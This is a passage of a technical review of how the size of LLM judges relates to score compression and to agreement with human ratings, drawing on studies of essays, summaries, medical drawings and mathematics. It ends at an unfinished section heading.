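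The direction of error follows size to some extent. All seven judges with fewer than 300 billion parameters were severe, while six of the eleven larger ones were lenient, and the rank correlation between mean signed error and total parameters is about 0.57. This is some evidence that larger judges give higher scores, but it comes mostly from comparisons between different companies' models. Results within the same family are mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave scores 0.32 points higher than V4-Flash did, but Nemotron-3-Ultra gave scores 0.30 points lower than Nemotron-3-Super did.

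### How compression varies with the task

Other essay datasets show compression too, though not all of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined five judges on the ELLIPSE essays. Human raters put 25.4% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, but no judge put more than 9.3% of its scores there for any trait. For each one-point rise in the human score, the judges' scores rose by 0.14 to 0.54 points, depending on the judge and trait. One human rater's score rose by only 0.44 to 0.54 points for each point of the other's. Most judges still fell short of the human raters, even though their comparison was easier because the reference score combined two raters and so contained less noise.

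On ENEM, Sunkavalli found that judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Regression to the mean exaggerates those figures, a problem the American ASAP essays avoid because they have a second rater. On two of the four ASAP sets, all eleven judges still compressed the scores. The third set showed no compression, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the median judge separated strong and weak essays more than the human raters did. So compression is common on essays but depends on the assignment as well as the judge.

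Multimodal models, which read images as well as text, compress scores on a medical scale. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people scored 0. Of the 100 drawings that people scored 5, GPT-5 gave a 4 to 60 and a 5 to 22, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three.

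These numbers make the bias look larger than it is, because any wrong score for a 0 or a 5 must lie closer to the middle. A fairer comparison is with an image model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human-scored drawings, since its errors are limited in the same way. GPT-5 scored 34.0% of the drawings too close to the middle, against 25.6% for the trained model, and its average score rose only slightly less steeply with the human score than the trained model's did. The compression is therefore real but much milder than on essays, and the extra scores fall on 1 and 4 instead of in the center of the scale. Giving GPT-5 thirty example drawings with their scores reduced the effect but did not remove it. All four judges are leading commercial models, so small size is unlikely to explain the compression.

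On an easier task, compression nearly disappears. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ten models rated the sentiment of 501 single sentences, and ten people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. Agreement between judges and people averaged 0.96 on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that behaves much like QWK for two sets of ratings. Agreement that high is possible only if compression is slight. Even if judges and people had ranked the sentences identically, the spread ratio would have to be at least about 0.76, and any disagreement about order would raise that minimum. The ten models include one with 27 billion parameters, so a fairly small judge can use the whole scale when the task is simple.

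### Favorite scores and ceilings

On chatbot answers, judges tend to give scores near the top of the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five judges with human raters on two collections of answers, BiGGen Bench and FLASK, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion, gave a 4 more often than the human raters did, and GPT-4o also favored 4.

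On a five-point scale, a judge that favors a score of 4, unlike one that favors 3, can raise the scores of the worst answers by more than it lowers those of the best. It can raise the worst by up to three points but lowers the best by at most one. Such a judge is lenient on average unless most of the answers are excellent, and it produces many ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer above the rejected one in only 50.1% of pairs on a five-point scale, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. The larger judge separated answers better, but the two models come from different companies, so size may not explain the difference.

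The smallest judge in the *Scoring Bias* study, Qwen3-8B, was unusually unstable. When the rubric listed the levels from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, 46% of its scores on BiGGen Bench changed, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's overall score distribution also shifted, while the other judges' distributions mostly kept their shape. The paper suggests that the model's small size may be the reason. However, when Roman numerals replaced the usual score labels on MT-Bench, 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores changed, compared with 40% of Qwen3-8B's.

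Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges from more model families in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. They had the judges score the same answers to science and mathematics questions on two scales, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. They then converted both sets of scores to a range of 0 to 100 and counted how many differed by more than 10 points.

| Judge family | Smallest judge | Middle judge | Largest judge |
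|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 51.1% | – | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 88.0% | 72.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 99.1% | – | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 (8B, 14B, 32B) | 15.7% | 19.5% | 21.0% |

Larger judges were steadier in three of the four families, but in Qwen3 the smallest was the steadiest. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found another exception when it reversed the numbering of the rubric's levels but kept their descriptions. The change affected Qwen3.5's 122-billion-parameter model more than the 27-billion one on four of five benchmarks. The spread of a judge's scores under one prompt therefore may not hold under another, especially if the judge is small.

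When nearly all outputs are good, an accurate judge will give nearly all of them high scores. Human scores also cluster near the top in that case, so the spread ratio stays near 1. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave its own answers the top score on a 0-to-5 scale in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. Many of those answers were probably correct, since about a fifth were to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics set that current models mostly solve. GPT-5-mini's scores also averaged 97.4 out of 100 on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests with no official answers. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of that average is due to good answers and how much to leniency.

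*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on research-level mathematics. The judges scored nine AI-written solutions to each problem, four correct and five incorrect, from 1 to 10. Qwen3-235B's scores clustered near 10 even more than Qwen3-30B's. This was not a ceiling effect, since most of the solutions were wrong. The larger Qwen model was still slightly better at telling right from wrong, with a 69% chance of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one, compared with 66% for the smaller. Both sizes of gpt-oss used a broad range of scores.

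### Same-family comparisons on AI-written outputs

A direct test of the claim would have several sizes of one model family score the same AI-written outputs, then compare the mean and standard deviation of each judge's scores with those of human raters. No published study appears to do all of this. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) has Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters score the SummEval summaries, which suits this test, but it mainly measures correlation.

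Laddha and colleagues used smaller Qwen2.5 models to judge the same summaries. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores correlated less with the experts' scores (0.18) than those of the 3- and 7-billion models did (0.33 and 0.36), but they had the lowest mean squared error (1.17, compared with 3.89 and 1.80). The smallest model may have given almost every summary a score near the human average, which would explain both results. This is a guess, because the results do not include the spread of the scores.

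The closest thing to a direct test comes from *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025), a project on simplifying German news sentences. Six language models wrote the simplifications. The judges were three versions of Qwen, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Each judge scored every simplification ten times for simplicity, preservation of meaning, and fluency, on a scale from 0 to 100.

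The first three rows of the table show the standard deviation across simplifications after averaging the ten scores. The last three show the estimated standard deviation for a single score, which adds back the run-to-run variation that the paper reports.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity, average of ten | 4.5 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| Meaning, average of ten | 10.2 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Fluency, average of ten | 6.6 | 7.6 | 12.7 |
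| Simplicity, single score | 9.6 | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Meaning, single score | 18.1 | 19.5 | 26.1 |
| Fluency, single score | 12.7 | 9.6 | 13.4 |

The averaged scores clearly support the claim. The largest judge's standard deviation was about three times the smallest's for simplicity, two and a half times for meaning and twice for fluency. With single scores the differences were much smaller, and for fluency the smallest and largest judges had almost the same spread. The 1.5B model gives quite different scores to the same text from one run to the next, and this noise hides how little its scores differ between texts. An evaluator who scores each text only once with each judge could easily miss the compression.

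Size may not be the only cause. DeepSeek built the two smaller judges from Qwen's mathematics models and the largest from a general one. Spread also varied between model families at similar sizes. The standard deviation of scores for meaning was 12.2 for Zephyr-7B and 19.3 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which is proportionally about as large a gap as between the 7B and 14B Qwen judges.

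Still, the result suggests that spread grows with size mainly among the smallest judges. Above 20 billion parameters, Nemotron is the only family in the essay data with a clear increase, and Qwen3's spread shrank with size on mathematics. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found a related pattern when judges compared two texts. Small models such as Ministral-3B and Llama 3.1 8B avoided choosing, with answers such as "Both" or "None", more often than larger models did.

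The extra spread in the German study came largely from low scores. For simplicity, the median stayed about the same across the three sizes, while the lowest score fell from 50 to 14. For fluency, the 14B judge gave more than half of the texts 100, and its standard deviation rose because it scored some of the others much lower. Meaning was the only criterion for which scores of 0 and 100 both became much more common.

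These simplifications had no human scores, but three experts rated 360 others from the same project. The experts also gave more than half of the texts 100 for fluency, and their scores for meaning included a cluster at 0, much like the 14B judge's. Korobeynikova and colleagues compared the experts with the average of three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The judges' scores varied less on all three criteria, partly because averaging reduces spread. The small judges' main fault on this task was overrating bad texts. They gave overall scores between 40 and 100 to a distinct group of texts that the experts had scored below 20.

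## How agreement with human ratings changes with judge size

As judges get larger, their agreement with human ratings rises steeply at first and then much more slowly. The most detailed evidence comes from *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, in which Diya Narayanan had six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, rate the SummEval summaries.

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Narayanan used these probabilities to calculate a weighted average of the digits 1 to 5, instead of having the judges write out their scores. A judge that gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3 therefore scores the summary 3.6. This method rules out unusable replies, which can be a serious problem with small models. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Qwen2.5 3B almost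 never returned a valid score for coherence.

The table shows how each judge's scores correlate with the average ratings of SummEval's three experts and of its five crowdworkers. The last column, η² (eta-squared), measures how well the scores separate the systems that wrote the summaries. All figures are averages over the four criteria.

| Judge | Correlation with experts | Correlation with crowdworkers | η² |
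|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.133 | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| 1.5B | 0.405 | 0.019 | 0.228 |
| 3B | 0.321 | 0.052 | 0.233 |
| 7B | 0.484 | 0.053 | 0.315 |
| 14B | 0.489 | 0.035 | 0.304 |
| 32B | 0.550 | 0.039 | 0.395 |

Increasing judge size from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain in agreement with the experts. Going from 7 to 32 billion added only 0.07. Over that range, agreement on coherence rose from 0.37 to 0.57, while agreement on consistency fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

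Even the largest judge agrees with human ratings much less than a human expert does. One expert's ratings correlate at 0.76 with the average of the other two. That figure is probably too high, because the experts saw one another's first-round ratings before giving their final ones, but the gap is large.

The 3B judge agreed less with the experts than the 1.5B judge did. Narayanan attributes this to the wording of the prompt but tried only one wording. Laddha and colleagues tested the same two models on the same summaries with their own prompt and found the opposite order, which fits that explanation. A difference of 0.1 in agreement between neighboring sizes may therefore have little to do with size.

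### Separating one system from another

η² is the share of the variance in a judge's scores that depends on which of the 16 systems wrote the summary:

η² = Σₛ n(x̄ₛ − x̄)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

Here x is the score of one summary, x̄ₛ is the average score of system s, x̄ is the average of all scores, and n is the number of summaries from each system (100). η² is 0 if every system has the same average, and 1 if a judge gives all of a system's summaries the same score but scores the systems differently. Random scores give about 0.009.

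The rise from 0.055 to 0.395 means that larger judges separate the systems more clearly, relative to the variation among each system's own summaries. It does not mean that their scores are more widely spread, because halving every score's distance from 3 divides both the numerator and the denominator of η² by four and leaves η² unchanged. A judge whose scores all fell between 2.9 and 3.1 could have the same η² as one that used the whole scale. The result therefore supports the claim that larger judges agree better with people, but it is not evidence about compression.

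Judges with 7 billion or more parameters have a higher η² than the experts, who average 0.265. This is not necessarily better, because it could mean that the judges' scores reflect each system's general style and miss differences between its good and bad summaries. Length is one such feature of style, since it varies between systems and affects the judges' scores. But removing its effect lowers the 32B judge's η² only to 0.369.

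### Gains below 10 billion parameters

A second Qwen family shows the same early gain on some tasks and no gain on others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets. On three of them, the judge picks the better of two answers. The fourth, Judge's Verdict, is pointwise, and the judge gives each answer one of three grades. The table shows how often the smallest and largest judges matched the reference.

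| Dataset | Items | 1.7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 pairs | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | 894 pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 pairs | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 answers | 59.5% | 53.0% |

LLMBar is an adversarial test whose pairs are meant to mislead a judge. The smallest model did no better than chance on it, but the 4B model reached 61.7%, so the first step up in size accounted for about 15 of the 21.5 points gained. Yang and colleagues compared each model with the next one up in size, and each MiniMax release with the next. After correction for multiple tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was statistically significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

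On Judge's Verdict, the largest model matched fewer human grades than the smallest. With 200 answers, the 95% intervals overlap (46% to 60% for the largest and 53% to 66% for the smallest), so this is not good evidence that large judges are worse. Any improvement would also be hard to detect because the human graders agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.92 on PandaLM). Still, there was no sign of a gain from size on the study's one pointwise task.

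Some models seem too small to score open-ended text at all. Laddha and colleagues found that the scores of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B had rank correlations below 0.08 with the reference scores on both SummEval and MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, where the reference scores came from much larger models, the correlation was about 0.47 for Qwen3 8B and above 0.5 for Qwen3 14B.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended requests, agreement with human scores was almost the same across model sizes within the Qwen3 family. The rank correlations were 0.352 for the 0.6B model, 0.364 for 1.7B, 0.374 for 4B and 0.379 for 32B. The paper lists these models as plain language models, separately from its judges, so their scores may not be comparable with those a model writes in reply to a rubric.

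*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that how evaluators obtain the score can change the apparent benefit of size. The researchers used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether answers met individual rubric criteria. They compared the models' written verdicts with those of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

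| Judge | Written verdict | Probe | Written verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.0% | 80.2% | 56.0% |
| 1.7B | 51.8% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| 4B | 79.0% | 91.3% | 80.8% |
| 8B | 88.8% | 91.4% | 84.6% |

These are weighted accuracies on one of the paper's two datasets. From the smallest model to the largest, written verdicts improved by 52 points and the probe by 11. The probe has an unfair advantage because it is trained on labeled examples, but it could not have reached 80% on the 0.6B model unless that model's activations carried most of the information it needed. Much of the larger models' improvement therefore came from turning that information into correct written verdicts. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect, since it made the 1.7B model's written verdicts more accurate than the untuned 8B model's. Each verdict concerns a single criterion, which makes the task easier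 than scoring overall quality.

### Essay judges above 20 billion parameters

Size was a weak predictor of agreement with human ratings among the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested on essays. QWK ranged from 0.268 for gpt-oss-20b to 0.604 for GLM-5.2, compared with 0.745 between human raters. The rank correlation between QWK and total parameters was 0.37 (p = 0.14).

This weak relation comes from the smaller models. Among the 13 models with more than 200 billion parameters, the rank correlation between size and agreement, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.02. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model at 1.6 trillion parameters, had a QWK of 0.47, below the median. Gemma-4-31B had a QWK of 0.578, which was not statistically significantly different from that of GLM-5.2, a model with 24 times as many parameters.

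Active parameters looked like a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (p = 0.04) across the 13 models with available figures. But Rangel and Davalos point out that this result depends on three models with the lowest scores, which activate only 3 to 5.1 billion parameters per token. Without them, the correlation among the other ten falls to about 0.07. This pattern is more consistent with judges needing a minimum number of active parameters than with agreement rising steadily as that number grows.

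Comparisons within families point the same way:

- Nemotron-3 rose from 0.28 at 30 billion parameters to 0.44 at 120 billion and 0.49 at 550 billion.
- gpt-oss rose from 0.27 at 20 billion to 0.32 at 120 billion.
- DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 0.47 from 284 billion to 1.6 trillion.
- GLM-5.3 fell from 0.54 at 321 billion to 0.50 at 753 billion.

Kucia and colleagues' results on the same collection of essays are also consistent with this, since their best judge was the 70B Llama rather than the 405B.

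Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had the highest score in the study, but its size is undisclosed. Its QWK of 0.748 is about the same as human raters reach with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.734. But Rangel and Davalos ran the proprietary models on only 50 essays, and the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.588 to 0.853. That overlaps with the interval of 0.42 to 0.76 for MiniMax-M2.7, which had the highest score of the open-weight models on those essays, at 0.610. Rankings on so few essays are unreliable. On these 50, gpt-oss-20b scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, the reverse of their order on the full thousand.

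The two Claude scores suggest that 0.6 is not a limit for language models. They are weak evidence about the effect of size, because a newer model may also be better trained and reason more before it answers.

Agreement on the Brazilian essays also varied little with price, which again stands in for size. The scores from each of Sunkavalli's twelve judges, from the cheap tier to the premium tier, correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56.

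The model size at which gains flatten depends on the task. Qwen judges made most of their gains by 4 billion parameters on pairs of answers and by 7 billion on summaries, while Nemotron was still improving on essays well above 30 billion. Larger judges have less room to improve on easy tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, 3% of the combinations of model and prompt had an average error above half a point when rating sentiment on a seven-point scale, compared with 97% when rating toxicity on the same scale.

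### Right answers, changed scales and misleading cues

Researchers can test a judge without human ratings by using questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues did this with the 568 science and mathematics answers that they also used to compare two scoring scales. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5.

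The last column of the table shows the share of scores that moved by more than 20 points out of 100 when the scale changed.

| Judge family | Discrimination (AUROC) | Scores that moved by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 0.916, 0.930 | 10.2%, 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.696, 0.888 | 92.6%, 84.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 0.875, 0.879, 0.879 | 86.1%, 50.5%, 45.1% |
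| Qwen3 (8B, 14B, 32B) | 0.841, 0.848, 0.841 | 14.1%, 15.3%, 17.8% |

Llama was the only family in which the larger model was much better at separating correct from incorrect answers. The 4B Gemma model did this almost exactly as well as the 27B model, but its scores were nearly twice as likely to move by more than 20 points. The larger Gemma would therefore help an evaluator a lot in comparing scores across scales, but not in ranking answers. The larger Qwen3 model was no better on either measure.

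*JudgeSense* (2026) tested the same three sizes of Qwen3 and found that model size did not predict stability under prompt changes. However, the researchers could measure the effect of a changed prompt only where a judge gave consistent answers to an unchanged one. The 8B model failed this requirement on two of the four tasks, the 14B model on one and the 32B model on none.

Larger models seem harder to mislead. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) added cues unrelated to quality to pairs of answers. For example, they rewrote the worse answer to sound more confident or to cite an authority, or told the judge that most people preferred it. Qwen3 8B reversed 22% of its correct verdicts and Qwen2.5 7B reversed 27%. Four stronger general models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2, reversed only 10% to 12%.

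These models come from different companies, so size may not be the cause. Training can also make up for small size. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on a large set of human preferences to give answers numerical scores, reversed 11% of its correct verdicts. Its test covered only nine of the twelve kinds of cue, because the others do not apply to a model that scores one answer at a time.

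Another approach estimates each judge's discrimination from the judges' own choices. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, model the probability that judge k prefers model i's answer to model j's as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the quality of the two models and γₖ is the judge's discrimination. A judge with γ near 0 chooses almost at random, and one with a high γ reliably picks the better model even when the difference is small. In a panel of eight judges, γ was 1.42 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.84 for Qwen3 235B. If two models differ in quality by 0.5, the smaller judge prefers the better one 67% of the time and the larger judge 81% of the time.

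But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output had a γ of only 0.05, equivalent to 51%, so parameter count alone doesn't guarantee discrimination. Xu and colleagues caution that γ is relative to the ranking their method infers from the panel. A judge with sound but unusual preferences would also get a low γ.

### Newer and specialized judges

A newer model can match an older one many times its size as a judge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared Qwen3 235B with two newer, smaller Qwen models on benchmarks of judging accuracy, to find a judge to help train the open Apertus models. Qwen3.6 27B scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 77.5% for the 235B model, and 76.5% on RewardBench 2, compared with 76.1%.

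The 235B and 27B models differ less in size than their total parameter counts suggest, because the 235B model activates only 22 billion parameters per token, while the 27B model activates all 27 billion. The third judge, Qwen3.5 35B, activates only 3 billion. It scored just 65.5% on RewardBench 2, although it was also newer than the 235B model. But it did slightly better than the 235B model on JudgeBench, so active parameters don't fully explain the differences in scores.

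Specialized training also helps. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), judges predicted which of two medical exam questions was harder for candidates. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 adapted to medicine, beat the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. Gemma-4-31B beat both 120-billion-parameter models in the study.

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected correlations between judges and medical experts from 13 studies. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters reached 0.83 after medical fine-tuning, which shows that a small judge can agree closely with experts on a narrow task. The studies used different tasks, so their correlations can't be used to rank the judges.

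### Whose ratings count

The Qwen2.5 judges' correlations with the crowdworkers' ratings of the SummEval summaries stayed between 0.019 and 0.053 from the smallest model to the largest. A researcher who had only these ratings would conclude instead that size makes no difference and that every judge is useless.

One crowdworker's ratings correlate at 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers largely agreed among themselves, and careless rating does not explain why the judges predict their ratings poorly. The judges are not the cause either, because the experts' average rating predicts the crowdworkers' average just as poorly, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072.

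The two panels seem to have rated different things. The system that wrote a summary explains 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than would arise by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings varied more with the source article, which explains 11% to 16% of their variance, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They responded to something that all sixteen summaries of an article had in common. Narayanan does not identify it or claim that the experts were right. The panels also followed different procedures, since only the experts had a second round.

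Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human annotations from 20 datasets. On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, but they call this speculation. The expert and non-expert ratings mostly came from different datasets, so the experts may have had harder tasks. SummEval avoids this problem because experts and non-experts rated the same summaries.

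The choice of dataset can also change which judge agrees better with people. Across 15 sets of graded ratings, GPT-4o's average correlation with human ratings was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for Mixtral 8x7B, a much weaker model. On SummEval alone, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.35 and Mixtral's was 0.48.

Sometimes a judge disagrees with human raters because its scores depend less on essay length. In the American essays, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.73 for human raters and 0.42 for the median model. Rangel and Davalos found that median QWK ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 across the seven essay assignments and was generally highest where human scores depended least on length. If raters reward length for its own sake, a judge that ignores it will have a lower QWK even though it follows the rubric more closely, so a larger judge could appear worse because it is better at ignoring length.

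The highest agreement a judge can reach with human ratings is also lower where people disagree with one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the correlation between Mistral-Small's scores and human scores was 0.423 on all responses but 0.239 on the most disputed ones.

Judges can still agree poorly with human raters who agree closely with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a very small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation between two raters averaged 0.967, which is unusually high, but the scores from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340. Both judges gave exactly the same score three times in a row to more than 90% of the answers, so random variation in their scores cannot explain the gap. Both were also lenient, Llama by 23 points and Qwen by 10. The study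 included no larger judge, so it is unclear how much of this disagreement a bigger model would have removed.

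## Why a weaker judge may underrate good outputs

Lower agreement with people can by itself make a judge underrate good work. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A small judge measures quality less accurately than a large one.
2. When a judge measures quality inaccurately, scores near the average keep its squared errors smallest.
3. A small judge therefore scores the best outputs furthest below the human score and the worst outputs furthest above it.

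The first premise holds mainly among small models, where agreement with human ratings rises steeply with size. The second is a mathematical result about the best strategy, which language models may not follow.

### The best guess about an uncertain output

Suppose that human scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a judge's reading of each output equals the human score plus a random error. An output with a reading of 5 could be excellent, or it could be a fairly good one with a large positive error. Fairly good outputs are much more common, so the best guess lies below 5. If scores and errors follow normal distributions, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is

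best guess = 3 + w × (reading − 3), where w = 1 / (1 + error variance)

The weight w equals r², the squared correlation between the readings and the human scores. Random errors cancel on average, so outputs with a human score of h receive an average score of 3 + r²(h − 3), which rises by only r² for each point of human score. The readings have a standard deviation of 1/r. Weighting them by r² gives the judge's scores a standard deviation of r, so the spread ratio equals the correlation.

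| Correlation r | Spread ratio | Rise in score per human point | Average score for outputs people scored 5 | Average score for outputs people scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 4.62 | 1.38 |

An output with a human score of 5 is two standard deviations above average. The weaker judge scores it 1.5 points below its human score, and the stronger judge scores it 0.38 points below. Each judge overrates the worst outputs by as much as it underrates this one.

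Applied to the correlations that Narayanan measured on news summaries, this would mean that Qwen2.5 0.5B rates an output that is two standard deviations above average as only 0.04 above. The 7B model would rate the same output about 0.5 standard deviations above average and the 32B model about 0.6, so most of the improvement comes between 0.5B and 7B.

The link between spread and correlation holds for any judge that reports the expected human score given its evidence, even if the scores are not normally distributed, because such a judge's errors are uncorrelated with its scores. In *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024), Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares set out the same relation for psychological tests. One of their examples uses three yes-or-no questions to measure a trait with a standard deviation of 1. Because three answers provide so little evidence, the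 best estimate for someone who answers yes to all three is only 1.22 above average, and the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.7.

A weak judge does not have to score this way, though. With r = 0.5, the same readings can produce very different scores:

| What the judge does with its readings | Spread ratio | Average score for outputs people scored 5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
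| Reports them unchanged | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| Shrinks them to the human spread | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Reports the best guess | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| Ignores them and always gives a 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

A judge that reports its readings unchanged scores the best outputs correctly on average but makes large errors on individual outputs. A judge that matches the human spread has the same squared error as one that gives every output a 3. Inaccuracy alone therefore does not make a judge underrate good outputs, so the argument also needs its second premise.

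The ends of the scale are an exception. A judge cannot give more than a 5, and limiting the same readings to the range 1 to 5 lowers the average for the best outputs to about 4.3. Random error alone can therefore make a judge underrate the best outputs.

### Do judges follow the rule?

Developers often train dedicated essay-scoring software to minimize squared error. As Uto explains in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026), this amounts to predicting the expected human score. But the general language models in most studies of judges were not trained on the human scores, so there is no obvious reason for their output to be an estimate of the expected human score.

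Language models sometimes shift their estimates toward the center of a range, as people do. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), Ma, Wang and Fountas had nine models estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations, showing each model its earlier trials along with the new one. Llama 4 Maverick's estimates of the ratio between two lines' lengths moved toward the center of the range.

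Blurring an image makes it weaker evidence, so blurring should strengthen this pull, as should a longer history of trials. More accurate models generally shifted in the expected direction more consistently, although two of the less accurate ones, Gemma 3 4B and Phi 4 Multimodal, also did fairly well. The general pattern is a problem for the argument, which assumes that weak judges allow for their own inaccuracy. The models could also learn the typical value from earlier trials, while a judge that scores one output at a time usually has no such history.

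Scores from actual judges allow a more direct test of whether judges report best guesses. If they do, their spread ratio should equal their correlation with human scores. We can compare the two using Rangel and Davalos's essay study and *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, which gives the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 70B's scores.

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked psychology assignments from three British universities on a scale from 0 to 100. On the 608 assignments in the test set, all three models marked weak work too high and strong work too low. Their combined marks were on average 11.6 points too high for assignments that people marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for those that people marked 70 or above.

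| Judges and task | Correlation | Spread ratio | Rise in score per human point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 open-weight models, American essays | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric, American essays | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Three leading models, British assignments | 0.40–0.54 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.25–0.30 |

Some of these values are estimates. Llama's correlation comes from its published QWK, spread and mean error. The correlations and spread ratios for the British assignments come from the published slopes and the correlation between each model's errors and the human marks.

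The last column is the product of the other two. For the American essays it is 0.33, close to the slope of 0.37 between the models' average scores for essays that people scored 1 and 6. The match is a reassuring check on the data, but it doesn't support the best-guess theory, because the slope equals this product for any judge.

Contrary to the theory's prediction, the spread ratio is at least slightly larger than the correlation in every row, and for Llama it is much larger. These judges use less of the scale than people do but more than their accuracy justifies. When Llama 70B scores an essay one point above its own average, the human score is only about 0.67 points above the human average. The judges still underrate good essays, because the slope of judge score on human score is below 1 whenever the spread ratio is less than 1/r.

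Different models also tend to make similar errors. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two or more points on the same 36 essays. They scored 24 of these too low, and those essays had a median length of 674 words, compared with 340 for the whole sample. The 12 they scored too high were short. Corsi and colleagues found that the three models' errors correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.78, even after controlling for the human mark.

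So the judges may give less weight to something that human raters reward, such as length, rather than measuring the same quality less accurately. The algebra is the same in both cases, since only the correlation matters, but a larger judge would help less if judges and human raters disagree about what makes an essay good.

### What a good essay gets from judges of different sizes

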